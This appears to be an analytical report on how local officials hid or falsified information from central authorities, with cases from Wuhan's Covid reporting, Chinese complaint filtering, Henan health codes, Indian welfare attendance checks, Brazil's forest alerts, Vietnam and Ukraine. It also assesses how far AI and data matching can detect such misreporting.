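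But the network depended on hospitals using it, and they had little obligation to do so. Lv, Luo and Duckett (2021), in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, explain that doctors could not enter cases themselves, so a designated office in each hospital did it for them. The law punished anyone who hid an outbreak, but set no penalty for reporting it by phone instead of through the network. Under national standards, hospitals were supposed to enter unknown infectious diseases within two hours, but the standards were not legally binding.

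The China CDC could advise hospitals and local disease-control centres but not give them orders. Local governments could give such orders, and a 2007 law had put them in charge of all but the most serious health emergencies.

### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

In mid-December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, began to see patients with pneumonia that did not respond to the usual medicines. On 27 December, a senior doctor at the city's main hospital for infectious diseases saw seven such patients from another hospital. Seven cases should have been enough to trigger the automatic check. But when doctors told their hospitals' reporting offices about such cases, the offices phoned the local disease-control centres instead of using the network.

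On 30 December, the city's health commission ordered hospitals to email it their cases by 4 p.m. that day. Local disease-control offices had counted 25 cases by then. Someone leaked the commission's orders online, and Gao Fu came across them in group chats that evening. He phoned the head of Wuhan's disease-control centre and learned that cases were well above the reporting threshold, according to Good Authority's *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (2020), by the political scientist Dali Yang. The first investigators from Beijing arrived the next morning.

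Hospitals entered the first cases in the network on 3 January. The same day, a district disease-control official told Wuhan Central Hospital to report cases only after superiors had given notice, according to a leaked hospital document described in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. Confirmed cases also needed approval from the city's health commission and then the province's. To use the network, a hospital now needed permission from all the tiers it was meant to bypass. Doctors at Wuhan Central said that an instruction to report cautiously turned into "trying not to report at all".

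Also from 3 January, Wuhan counted patients only if they had been to the Huanan seafood market or had close contact with a patient who had. This rule excluded patients with no link to the market, who were the best evidence that the virus was spreading between people because they must have caught it somewhere else. Zhang Jixian, the doctor whom Hubei officially credits with first reporting the disease, had already found three such patients in one family.

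Liu relays the account of a doctor who attended a meeting on 10 January. Wuhan's officials presented 41 confirmed cases and more than 100 untested suspected cases, and experts sent from Beijing wanted both groups reported. The next day the city announced only the 41, fewer than three in ten of the cases it knew about. It reported no new confirmed cases from 5 to 17 January, a period when both the city and the province held their annual political meetings. On 20 January China publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, and three days later it closed off Wuhan.

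The failure to use the network may have delayed Beijing by only a few days, from about 27 to 30 December. Local officials then withheld or excluded cases for almost three weeks, which probably did more harm. The New York Times cites one study that found acting a week earlier could have cut infections by two thirds, and another that found acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95% of China's cases. Better information would have achieved these reductions only if it had led to earlier action, which is uncertain because a party journal later revealed that the national leadership knew of the outbreak by 7 January, two weeks before Xi publicly called for an all-out effort.

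### Who was responsible?

Local authorities maintained they had passed the information to the China CDC promptly at the end of December. In February 2020 Hubei gave Zhang an award for getting her hospital to report several cases on 29 December. Dali Yang points out that the award only drew attention to the earlier cases, which nobody had reported. A deputy director of the China CDC admitted that the network was "not activated that expeditiously". Wuhan's mayor said the city had needed approval from above to release information. The need for approval may help to explain why the city told the public so little, but it doesn't explain why hospitals kept cases out of a database that only health authorities could read.

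The centre also tried to avoid blame. On 19 January the National Health Commission, which oversees the China CDC, praised its own work but said the main responsibility lay with the local authorities, who said they had done well under the commission's leadership. Dali Yang describes this exchange in an interview with Peaple (*Dali Yang*, 2024) and attributes the failure partly to incentives. Wuhan wanted to protect its economy, hospitals did not want to reveal that their doctors might be infected, and local disease-control centres answered to local health commissions.

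Dali Yang also blames mistaken beliefs. Most of the first known patients had a link to the market, so experts assumed the virus came from animals there and would not spread much. Some leading experts feared a broader definition would mean testing too many people during the flu season. Lv and colleagues put more of the blame on the city, which they say added the market requirement to the national experts' criteria. If Dali Yang is right, even hospitals that entered every qualifying case would have sent Beijing a misleading picture.

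Some of the failure was ordinary neglect. A doctor at a Wuhan fever clinic told the South China Morning Post that he had never heard of the system and would not have bothered to use it, because he had nothing to gain from reporting and nobody would blame him for not doing it.

### What China has changed since

Most of the important reforms came after China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Dali Yang, 2026) describes two laws that took effect in late 2025. They forbid officials to conceal, delay or interfere with reports, and protect people who report in good faith. They also let officials take the strictest measures against a new disease before anyone has identified its cause. In February 2026 the government added rewards for those who first report a major outbreak. A national disease-control administration,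 created in 2021, has more authority than the China CDC had.

The new rules also make the central government less dependent on someone deciding to report a case. They require monitoring of visits to fever clinics, online drug sales and public comments. If sales of fever medicine suddenly doubled in one city, national online pharmacies would have a record even if every hospital there reported nothing. However, hospitals still send unusual signals to their local disease-control centre.

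Lv and colleagues proposed connecting the network to hospitals' diagnosis and treatment records so that it could detect outbreaks automatically. No hospital office would then have to decide whether to enter a case. But they warned that the problem could return in another form as long as local leaders can still give binding orders. A leader could, for example, discourage doctors from ordering the test or writing down the diagnosis.

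Dali Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled Covid-19, but he thinks the first uncertain days will remain the hardest because people who pass on bad news may still suffer for it. He made this forecast in April 2026, when the laws and systems it concerns had been in place for only a few months.

### Complaints that stopped at the prefecture

Chinese citizens often complain about officials online, and the party's propaganda departments summarise these complaints for their superiors. In principle, this gives the centre information that does not originate with local officials. But although each department reports to the one above it, the local party secretary decides whether the department's head is promoted.

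In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) compared what one such department knew with what it passed on to the province. They used emails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China, which they call J. Prefecture. The emails contained 643 monitoring reports covering 3,423 complaints. The department sent some of the reports to the province and kept others for itself.

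They focused on January to November 2014, when the emails were most numerous. After they removed exact duplicates, 1,412 complaints remained. The department had sent 590 of these to the province.

| Complaint alleges wrongdoing by | Complaints | Sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own government | 78 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders | 187 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 50% |

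A county counted as having ties if at least two members of the prefecture's top party committee had been born or worked there. The department told the province that a police chief in one county had been accused of torturing suspects, but it did not pass on a complaint that officers in another county had beaten citizens for amusement.

Pan and Chen checked several innocent explanations, such as the department choosing complaints that were more important, more reliable or the province's responsibility. Complaints against the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up. The result for counties with ties is weaker. A simple test on the counts in the table suggests that a gap of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the result is even less certain once the other explanations are taken into account.

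The study covers a single prefecture, and its officials may have told the province more by phone or in person. But J. Prefecture does not look unusual, since Pan and Chen found the same pattern of career incentives in 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures.

### Why omission is harder to punish

About 84% of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, and most remained public. On sites the prefecture controlled, complaints about its own wrongdoing were more likely to disappear. The province could have found most of the remaining complaints with a search engine but apparently did not look, so the department mostly did not need to delete them.

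Selective reporting is harder to prove than falsification, which an inspector can prove with one false statement and the document that contradicts it. In J. Prefecture, the department reported regularly, as required, and the complaints it passed on were real. Any single omission could be innocent, because a summary has to leave things out. The bias shows only in the overall pattern, which an inspector can't see without the complaints the department withheld.

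The department passed on 43% of complaints that did not accuse the prefecture's own government. At that rate, about 34 of the 78 complaints against the prefecture would have reached the province, instead of 17. There would be little to punish, because nobody could say which 17 were missing or prove that any one of them should have been sent.

### Could the centre read the complaints itself?

The province failed to look partly because of the cost of labor. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding every strike mentioned over a three-year period on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, would take 2,080 hours of reading, about a year's work for one person. When they wrote, the central government was building a system to extract information from social media, but it would cover officials only down to the prefecture level. Language models, AI systems that process text, can now read and sort this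 many posts cheaply enough to cover every county and township.

This would bypass the filter in J. Prefecture for most complaints, because those were posted on sites the prefecture didn't control. It could also produce useful leads. Pan and Chen cite earlier research finding that Weibo posts linking officials to corruption predicted later charges. A model could also check the propaganda departments by comparing their summaries with the public posts and measuring what each department tends to leave out.

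False alarms are a weaker objection to such a system than to a search for dissidents, because allegations against officials are much more common than dissidents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider a model that is 99% accurate and searches for dissidents who make up one person in 10,000. Among a million people, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag almost 10,000. Allegations against officials made up 28% of the complaints that J. Prefecture's department collected. At that rate, about 97% of the posts the same model flagged would actually contain allegations. The share would be lower if the model had to search everything people post.

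An allegation made by a real person may still be false, and a language model cannot determine from a post whether an official took a bribe. Someone has to investigate, and if the centre sends the complaint back to the prefecture, the same leaders regain control of it. Officials would also have more reason to stop complaints from appearing, by threatening the people who write them or steering them to local websites. They could also use language models to bury real complaints under invented praise.

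Public visibility also does not guarantee honesty. In *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that after Chinese cities began publishing on social media, those whose citizens were active in public affairs exaggerated GDP less, while the others exaggerated it more. A central government using AI to read posts would therefore learn most from places where people still feel able to complain.

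### Health codes in Henan

In Wuhan and J. Prefecture, local officials kept true information out of a system. In Henan province in 2022, they put false information in.

During the pandemic in China, a code on each person's phone showed whether they might be infected. People with a green code could travel and enter public places, while those with a red code had to quarantine. The codes enforced Beijing's zero-Covid policy, but Henan province had its own rules for them, and officials in its capital, Zhengzhou, could have people's codes changed.

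That spring, several rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings online. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported that in June, depositors who travelled to Zhengzhou to get their money back or protest had their codes turn red when they scanned in at the main railway station. Zhengzhou's public hotline told the Global Times that the red codes had not come from the city. Local staff reportedly blamed database errors.

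But Zhengzhou's own investigators soon found that two officials at the city's epidemic command centre had decided to turn depositors' health codes red, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. One of them also helped run the party commission responsible for law and order. They had two other officials and a deputy manager at a local data company carry out the decision. Red codes went to 1,317 depositors, including 871 who were not in Henan. The city dismissed one of the two officials who made the decision and demoted the other. The three people who carried it out received demerits.

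The investigators worked for the same city as the culprits, so they may have had reason not to ask whether anyone more senior was involved. The punishments did not clearly end the practice. *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reports that some depositors' codes turned red again in July.

More accurate infection predictions would not have protected the depositors, because people overrode the system's results. Anyone in Beijing who looked at the database would have seen 1,317 people listed as health risks. The abuse came to light quickly because each victim could see the code on their own phone and knew it was false. Patients whom Wuhan left out of its count had no such evidence, and neither did the people whose complaints never left J. Prefecture.

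In each case the local person had more to fear from a local superior than from the centre. Hospital offices in Wuhan took orders from the city, the propaganda department depended on the prefecture's party secretary, and the data company's manager did what Zhengzhou's officials asked. The survey teams that reduced exaggeration in China's counties were different because the national statistics bureau appointed and paid them. Where the centre cannot employ the person who enters the data, it could at least have the software send it a record of every manual change. In Henan, such a record would have shown more than a thousand codes turning red with no test result or infected contact to explain them, but someone in Beijing would still have had to check it.

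## What have other countries found when they automated the watching of local officials?

Outside China, automation has worked best where someone could check the data independently and a higher authority was willing to act on it. A payment reform in one Indian state cut spending on a jobs scheme by 24% without reducing the work people got, and satellite alerts helped Brazil slow deforestation in the Amazon. Elsewhere, officials faked the data or their superiors ignored it. Most of these systems relied on payment databases, fingerprint readers, telephones or satellites. AI itself is important mainly in the face checks that India introduced in 2026.

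### Naming workers before the money arrives

From 2006, an Indian scheme guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The central government provided the money, and village councils hired the workers. Some officials invented "ghost workers" and kept their wages.

In Bihar, a poor northern state, councils used to receive the money in advance. When it ran out, they asked for more, and officials at two higher tiers, the block and the district, had to approve the request. The request did not list who had worked. Councils entered the names in a public database later, and after six months the average council had accounted for only about 60% of its spending. By then, a worker an auditor wanted to question might have moved away or forgotten the details.

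In September 2012 the state reversed the order in a randomly chosen group of blocks. Councils there had to enter each worker's name and pay in a financial database, and the entry triggered the payment to the council without approval from block or district officials. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2022) compares these blocks with others that kept the old system. The study covered 195 blocks with 33 million inhabitants.

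Village officials still entered the data and could type a false name, but an auditor could now look for that person straight away. Even so, the reform might have increased theft, because block and district officials could no longer demand a share of what village officials stole, which made stealing more profitable.

Spending fell by 24% relative to the blocks with the old system. A separate household survey found no fall in the number of people employed, their wages or the projects built. If the same work cost 24% less, at least 24 of every 100 rupees had previously not been spent on it. The economists also compared six million names in the scheme's database with a census. Among households with a single listed worker, the share missing from the census fell by 5%. The scheme's officials had to declare their wealth, and the median declaration was 14% lower where the reform applied.

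However, workers waited longer for their wages because money arrived only after the council had entered their details, and most councils had to do this on a computer at the block office. Some spending may also have been delayed until after the trial ended, which would make the savings look too large.

The trial lasted only seven months. The scheme's officials lobbied hard against the reform. They could argue that it was destroying the scheme because the state could see only that spending had fallen and payments were slower, and the household survey that contradicted them was not yet ready.

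The full results later helped the national ministry win approval for a similar reform across India in 2015. Districts had been adopting such systems at different times since 2012, and Banerjee and colleagues found that spending on wages fell by 19% in the year a district switched. Spending stayed lower for several years, so late payments cannot explain the fall, and officials apparently found no easy way around the system. But the economists had less data on the national reform, so it is less certain that the whole saving came from reduced theft. One of them, Santhosh Mathew, had helped design the Bihar reform as head of the state's rural development department.

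The savings in Bihar went to the government, but a different reform in Andhra Pradesh, a southern state, benefited workers. It required them to confirm their identity biometrically when they collected their wages. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar found in 2016 that workers' incomes rose while government spending stayed the same, so less money was being lost before it reached them.

### Fingerprints in Karnataka's health centres

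Karnataka, another southern state, tried to stop doctors and nurses from skipping work. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the state gave 140 of 322 sampled rural health centres a fingerprint reader connected to a mobile phone. Staff had to press a thumb on it at the start and end of each day. The other 182 centres kept their paper registers.

*The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2016) reports that Karnataka's fingerprint readers raised staff presence by 15%, but mainly among lower-level staff, and that doctors' attendance did not improve. J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* explains that the government had accurate attendance data in real time but could not enforce the rewards and penalties it had planned. Karnataka ended the programme. In the exaggeration model, the readers raised *p*, the chance of detection,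 while *F*, the penalty, stayed close to zero.

Babies' health seemed to improve. Dhaliwal and Hanna's working paper, *Deal with the Devil* (2014), found that babies in the areas with fingerprint readers were 26% less likely to weigh under 2.5 kg, and that doctors delivered 16% more babies. But women in those areas switched from the monitored centres to larger public hospitals and private ones, so some of the benefit may have come from those hospitals rather than from better staff attendance at the centres.

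The state has since returned to the idea three times. In April 2022 it ordered biometric attendance at more than 3,000 health offices and hospitals, and from August 2024 staff had to sign in on phones that recorded their location, according to HRKatha, a news site for personnel managers. In February 2026 it announced face recognition and said doctors' pay would depend on their verified hours. Doctors had reportedly been marking their attendance biometrically and then leaving (Annapurna, 2026, *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance*). Face recognition makes it harder to sign in for a colleague, but it doesn't stop a doctor from signing in and going home. Tying pay to attendance addresses the weakness that ended the first programme, provided the state withholds the money.

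### Telephoning the farmers

A cheaper method is to ask the people a programme is supposed to help. In May 2018 the state of Telangana began a subsidy programme that paid nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers. Local agricultural officers had to hand out the cheques. In randomly selected areas, the state told the officers that it would measure their work by telephoning farmers.

*Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) found that phone-based monitoring reduced the number of farmers who never received their money by 7.8%. Most farmers would have been paid anyway, so the share who received the money rose by only a little over one percentage point. But the monitoring cost only 3.6 cents for each additional dollar that reached a farmer, according to the World Bank's catalogue entry for the study (2025).

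The officers could not edit the answers, and the announcement alone changed their behaviour. It is unclear whether the effect would have lasted. If officers had learned that nothing happened to those with bad results, they might have stopped worrying about the calls, as Karnataka's doctors seem to have done with the fingerprint readers. Telangana soon began paying the subsidy straight into farmers' bank accounts, so the officers no longer had cheques to deliver.

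The method also depends on real recipients who know what the government owes them. It would work less well when officials supply the telephone numbers, or for something like air quality, which people can't measure themselves.

### Photographs of photographs

The payment reform made false names easier to check, but it could not show whether a real person had turned up for work. India's rural development ministry introduced an attendance app for the jobs scheme in 2021 and made it compulsory in 2022. A local supervisor had to photograph the workers at the start and end of each day.

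On 8 July 2025 the ministry sent the states a letter listing at least seven ways people were misusing the app, according to Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers*. Supervisors uploaded unrelated pictures or photographed old photographs. They used the same picture for several lists of workers, and the number or sex of the people in a picture did not match the list. Morning and afternoon pictures showed different people, or the afternoon picture was missing. The app was supposed to block the next day's attendance when there was no afternoon picture, but supervisors got round this by deleting and reinstalling it.

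The ministry told state, district and block offices to check every photograph by hand with their existing staff. The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay* criticises the extra burden on local offices. The order also gave much of the checking back to the local administration whose figures the app was meant to make more trustworthy. The ministry planned to pay workers for only half a day if one of the two photographs was missing, even though they did not control the app.

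Manual checks were never likely to be thorough. The scheme's successor provided 316.9 million days of work between its start on 1 July 2026 and 24 September, according to IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). That is an average of about 3.7 million workers a day whose attendance has to be checked.

### Face recognition in 2026

In March 2026 the government added face recognition, which uses machine learning to compare a worker's face with a stored picture. This made the jobs scheme one of the largest uses of AI monitoring anywhere. But the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026) reports that people continued to fake attendance by holding photographs up to the camera.

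The worst known case is in Jaisalmer, a desert district in Rajasthan. The ministry learned in August of about 256,000 duplicated photographs in the state's face checks, about 205,000 of them from Jaisalmer. Webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026) reports that five teams of inspectors went to the villages and, in most places, found no workers and no sign of any work. Investigators suspected that someone had made a copy of the official app that accepted old photographs. Attendance was also reportedly recorded from more than 50 metres outside work sites, although the app was supposed to work only within that distance.

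The face check tests only whether the picture matches a registered worker, so an old picture of a real worker passes. Duplicates exposed the fraud because the same image kept appearing and because so many came from a few villages, two of which accounted for more than half of the district's duplicates. Fraud spread over many districts, with a new picture each time, might have gone unnoticed.

In October the government released a more secure app, developed with help from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026). Its AI is supposed to accept only a live person in front of the camera. If officials find fake attendance, payments for that project stop automatically until someone corrects the fault, so nobody has to decide to impose the penalty. But Andhra Jyothy lists exceptions for places without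 a mobile signal, for elderly and disabled workers, and for technical faults. The government needs these exceptions to avoid punishing honest workers, yet a dishonest supervisor can claim that the signal was down.

It is too early to know whether the new app works. In early November an opposition politician, Jairam Ramesh, alleged that people had used copied apps to fake attendance in two districts of Uttar Pradesh, as Webindia123's *How much sin BJP left to commit in name of Ram?* (2026) reports. Even if the allegation is true, the fraud may have happened before the update.

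The government also plans to use AI in the scheme's audits to identify possible irregularities, with people making the decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026).

Stricter checks can also exclude people who deserve the money. LibTech (2026), an Indian research group, found that the number of registered workers fell by about 6.76 million, or 2.5%, in 15 days around the start of the new scheme. Earlier digital requirements had coincided with similar falls. Some of the deleted names may have been fake, but the number of active workers, those who had worked in recent years, also fell by 2.6 million to 105.7 million. By late September the government counted 108.8 million active workers, more than before the fall. It is unclear from this total whether the people who lost their registration got it back.

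### Brazil's forest alerts

Satellite monitoring doesn't need a supervisor with a phone. In 2004 Brazil's space research institute, INPE, began using satellite images to detect new clearings in the Amazon every two weeks and sending alerts to IBAMA, the federal environmental police. Before that, the government measured clearing once a year, so inspectors often arrived long after the loggers had left. With the alerts, inspectors could sometimes catch loggers while their machinery was still there.

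The alerts mainly helped the government catch landowners and loggers, but they also let it see what was happening in a municipality without asking the mayor, who has reasons to ignore deforestation. Pailler found in 2018 that deforestation rose by 8% to 10% in years when the mayor was running for re-election. From 2008, the federal government used satellite data to list the municipalities with the most clearing, and inspected them more strictly.

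Assunção, Gandour and Rocha used cloud cover to measure the effect of the alerts. The satellites could not see through clouds, so a municipality with an unusually cloudy year had fewer alerts and fines for reasons unrelated to how much forest its farmers wanted to clear. The economists found that more clearing followed in these municipalities. An early version of their study estimated that the system saved roughly 59,000 square kilometres of forest between 2007 and 2011, more than Brazil lost in those years.

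Landowners adapted to some extent. The first system could detect only clearings larger than 25 hectares (about 35 football pitches), and small clearings became a larger share of the total. INPE later introduced sharper images.

A change of government had a much larger effect. President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019, called INPE's figures lies and dismissed its director that August. The alerts continued, but in 2022 the mapping network MapBiomas found that IBAMA had acted on only about 2% of them since 2019. Annual clearing rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to 13,000 in 2021. After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to power in 2023 and strengthened enforcement, it fell to about 5,800 by 2025. Beef and soya prices also affect how much forest farmers clear, but the rise and fall did not follow changes in the quality of the satellites.

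Bolsonaro's government could ignore the figures more easily than hide them. INPE's annual survey used finer images than the alerts, and a Brazilian research group, Imazon, ran its own alerts from public satellite data. In 2021 the government held back the annual figure until after that year's UN climate summit, then published it.

### Counting secure villages in Vietnam

Computers processed local reports long before AI did. In January 1967 the United States introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure who controlled the countryside of South Vietnam. Every month, American advisers graded about 12,000 hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators, such as enemy activity and local government, and a computer in Saigon combined the grades.

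The computer added up the reports correctly, but the reports depended on the advisers' judgement. Each adviser was responsible for dozens of hamlets and could visit only some of them each month, so much of the information came from South Vietnamese officials and interpreters. Both governments also wanted to see progress. In late 1967 American officials cited the system as evidence that 67% of the population lived in relatively secure areas. The figure fell to about 60% after the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on more than a hundred towns and cities that began at the end of January 1968.

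The Tet offensive does not prove that the hamlet grades were false. Many of the attackers came from outside the hamlets and targeted the cities, which the grading system was not designed to assess, so even honest grading could have missed the offensive.

In 1970 the Americans changed the system to make it harder to manipulate. Advisers now answered detailed questions about each hamlet, and a computer turned their answers into a grade using a formula they did not know, so they could no longer choose the grade themselves. Teams of Vietnamese interviewers separately surveyed public opinion, which provided a partial check.

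Commanders used the computer's grades to help decide where to bomb. Dell and Querubin (2018) compared hamlets whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff between two grades. These hamlets were almost identical, but those with the worse grade suffered more bombing. The bombing strengthened the communist insurgents in the places it hit, so although the grades were a usable measure of security, commanders made security worse by the way they responded to them.

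The army's count of enemy dead was much less protected against lying, because units generally counted the bodies themselves and commanders rewarded high numbers. In Douglas Kinnard's later survey of American generals who had served in Vietnam, 61% said that units had often inflated the count.

### Video from the front in Ukraine

Ukraine has tried to solve the same problem with video from attack drones. Under a programme that began in 2024, units earned points for hitting Russian soldiers and equipment, but only if they uploaded video of the strike for analysts to check. They could exchange the points for new drones in an online marketplace. The government could change the point values to influence what units attacked, and in 2025 it raised the reward for killing a soldier from six points to twelve. For December 2025, the government reported about 35,000 Russian losses confirmed by video.

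A unit still chooses which video to send, but faking a strike on video is much harder than writing down a false number. Many drones watch the same stretch of front, so other footage may contradict a false claim. But some soldiers told the BBC that units claimed each other's hits or struck vehicles already out of action to collect more points. The system also favours targets that drones can film. Outsiders cannot check the national total because most of the footage is secret, and Ukraine has an interest in reporting high Russian losses.

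Russian commanders had drones too, but false reports still reached senior leaders. In November 2024 Russian media reported that a senior general had lost his command after subordinates falsely claimed to have taken villages near Siversk, in eastern Ukraine. Russian military bloggers call this taking a village "on credit", because the unit then has to capture what it has already reported capturing. A year later, Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Vladimir Putin that Russian forces had taken the city of Kupiansk. Three weeks later, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, filmed himself at the entrance to the city.

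Russian units also produced their own video. A few soldiers could slip into a village, raise a flag for a drone to film, and retreat or die soon afterwards. The footage was genuine, but it proved only that soldiers had got there. Their superiors could still treat it as proof that the army held the village.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| System | Could local staff influence the data? | Independent benchmark | Response from above |
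|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar payments | Yes, they entered the names | Household survey and census | Stopped the trial, later adopted a similar reform nationally |
| Karnataka fingerprints | Little, though they could sign in and leave | Researchers' unannounced visits | Rarely enforced penalties |
| Telangana calls | Very little | Payment records | Warned officers in advance |
| Indian attendance app | Yes, they took the photographs | Occasional site visits | Ordered manual checks, then added AI and automatic payment stops |
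| Brazilian forest alerts | No | Annual survey and other satellite data | Strong or weak, depending on the president |
| Vietnam hamlet grades | Yes, through advisers' sources | Partial, from opinion surveys | Used grades to choose bombing targets |
| Ukrainian strike video | Partly, they chose what to send | Other drones' footage | Rewarded confirmed hits with equipment |

Keeping local staff away from the data helps, but it was neither necessary nor enough. Village officials in Bihar typed every entry themselves, and the reform still saved money because an auditor could quickly compare the names with real people. Karnataka had accurate data but did little with it. The cases differ in too many other ways to show how much each column matters. Governments may also be more willing to let researchers study programmes they expect to succeed.

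A benchmark can also protect a reform from its opponents. Bihar's officials defeated the payment trial when the only available figures seemed to support them, and the household survey later helped to revive it. The false figures in the Uzbek cotton affair and the inflated vaccination figures were also discovered only when someone checked evidence other than the reports.

Whether a system survived depended partly on who disliked it. Bihar's officials got rid of theirs in seven months, and Karnataka's government was unwilling to punish doctors, who are hard to recruit for rural posts. The labourers in India's jobs scheme had less influence. By 2023 they were protesting in Delhi against the attendance app, and the government responded by making the checks stricter over the next three years.

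## Can AI catch misreporting by comparing many sources of data?

AI can make false reports harder to hide by comparing them with records that the reporting official does not control. Chinese anti-corruption agencies say they have caught thousands of officials this way, but they have published little that would let outsiders judge how many cases their systems miss. Most of the systems look for theft and bribery rather than false figures sent to the central government, and many rely more on simple matching rules than on machine learning.

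### How the comparison works

Suppose a county reports that its industrial output grew by 8%. Software links this report to other records of the same firms, such as tax invoices, electricity bills, bank payments and satellite images. A model then estimates how much growth those records imply, perhaps 3%. If the gap between the reported and estimated growth is larger than the model's usual error, the software flags the county and an inspector investigates.

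In a small case in Yuechi, a county in Sichuan province, software flagged a nursing home that was spending 20% more than the county average on each of its very poor residents. Investigators found that the deputy director had fabricated care subsidies, according to a Chinese article that Cowhig (2026) translated in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*.

Using many records helps because each one is a poor guide by itself. Suppose electricity use predicts a county's growth with a typical error of 4 percentage points. A county that adds 4 points to its growth will not stand out. Averaging four equally good indicators would halve the error to 2 points if their errors were unrelated. Usually they are related, because a shift from heavy industry to services lowers both power use and freight. If each of *n* indicators has a typical error of *σ*, and the correlation between any two errors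 is *ρ*, the error of their average is

*σ*√((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*).

With a correlation of 0.5, four indicators reduce the error from 4 points to only 3.2, and sixteen reduce it to 2.9. A few records of different kinds are therefore more useful than many similar ones.

Getting the records is often the hardest part of comparing them. In 2021 Fengjie, a county in Chongqing, set up a platform to monitor village finances and subsidies, and it found nearly 10,000 anomalies. But Chongqing Daily (2024) reports that other departments' data were often out of date or unavailable. The county's discipline officials later called the departments together and told them to open their databases.

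### Zero Trust

The best-known system of this kind is "Zero Trust", which the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the party's discipline bodies. According to Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019), it could search more than 150 protected databases belonging to central and local governments, and discipline officials spent many hours marking suspicious entries in old data to train it.

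The system mapped each official's relatives and friends and searched for events in that circle such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract. It calculated how likely each event was to involve corruption and alerted the authorities if the likelihood passed a set threshold. It could also check a report against satellite images, for example to see whether a village had built the road it had received money for.

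From 2012 to early 2019, Zero Trust caught 8,721 government employees, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The party disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide over about the same period, so the system accounted for roughly 0.6% of the total. It ran in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. These totals don't suggest that places with the system caught more officials than places without it, but the comparison is rough because places employ different numbers of officials and may have adopted the system at different times.

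The developers chose poor and remote places to avoid resistance from powerful officials, but three local governments in Hunan province had still stopped using the system by 2019. One researcher told Chen that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". The local governments did not comment, so their reasons are unconfirmed. In Xiushui, a county in Jiangxi province, a discipline official said that nobody had volunteered data, but most had handed it over under "a bit of pressure". Some officials there pointed out that no law gave the system a right to the data.

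A researcher said Zero Trust could quickly identify a corrupt official but was not very good at explaining how it had reached that conclusion. An inspector who receives only a name and a probability does not know which document to ask for.

### Screening public tenders

Later systems have focused on public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts and experts score their bids. Tenders leave a detailed record of who bid, who scored the bids and who won. A series of tenders may look abnormal even if each one looks normal on its own.

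In Phoenix's *AI Catches Corrupt Officials* (2026), Wang Conghu, a specialist in public procurement at Renmin University, gives the example of five or six firms that often bid together, with the same one always winning over many years. If six firms had equal chances, the probability of the same one winning ten tenders in a row would be about one in ten million. The pattern is a good reason to check who owns the other firms, though the winner may simply be the best.

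The case the party has publicised most comes from Jiangshan, a small city in Zhejiang province, where 26 firms had bid to install lighting in the city centre. *AI Steps Into Tendering* (Lü Qian, 2026) describes how investigators ran the old records through a new system years later. The winner's qualifications were unremarkable, but its score was well above average, and the system flagged possible expert bias and bid-rigging.

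Investigators then found that the winning firm's owner had paid 500,000 yuan in bribes with the help of Feng Jiang, an official who managed state assets. They used the system to recheck Feng's other projects and found one from 2020 in which Feng had written the requirements to fit a particular firm's products and taken more than 200,000 yuan. A court sentenced Feng to two and a half years in prison in November 2025, according to Reuters (2026).

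A case in Wugang, Hunan, is closer to misreporting. Construction projects worth more than 4 million yuan must go to public tender. A state-owned company divided work on one road into two projects worth about 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan. Both figures could have been accurate, so checking either contract alone would have found nothing wrong. A model built to find split projects flagged them, and investigators found they had the same location, purpose and funding source. Phoenix reports that the authorities opened cases against three people, including the company's chairman.

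In February 2026, eight national agencies called for AI to check tender documents and search for signs of bid-rigging. Selected provinces and cities were to begin that year, according to *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding* (Zhu, 2026). By June, a system in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, had checked more than 200,000 bid documents and helped police with 324 bid-rigging cases. Shanghai has used another system to recheck 12,000 past projects, but that figure doesn't show how much fraud the system found.

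### What the party's discipline body plans

In January 2026, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's anti-corruption body, called for faster work on a digital inspection system. Projects under way include data centres, platforms for monitoring how officials use their power, and shared workspaces for investigators (Yang Zekun, 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*).

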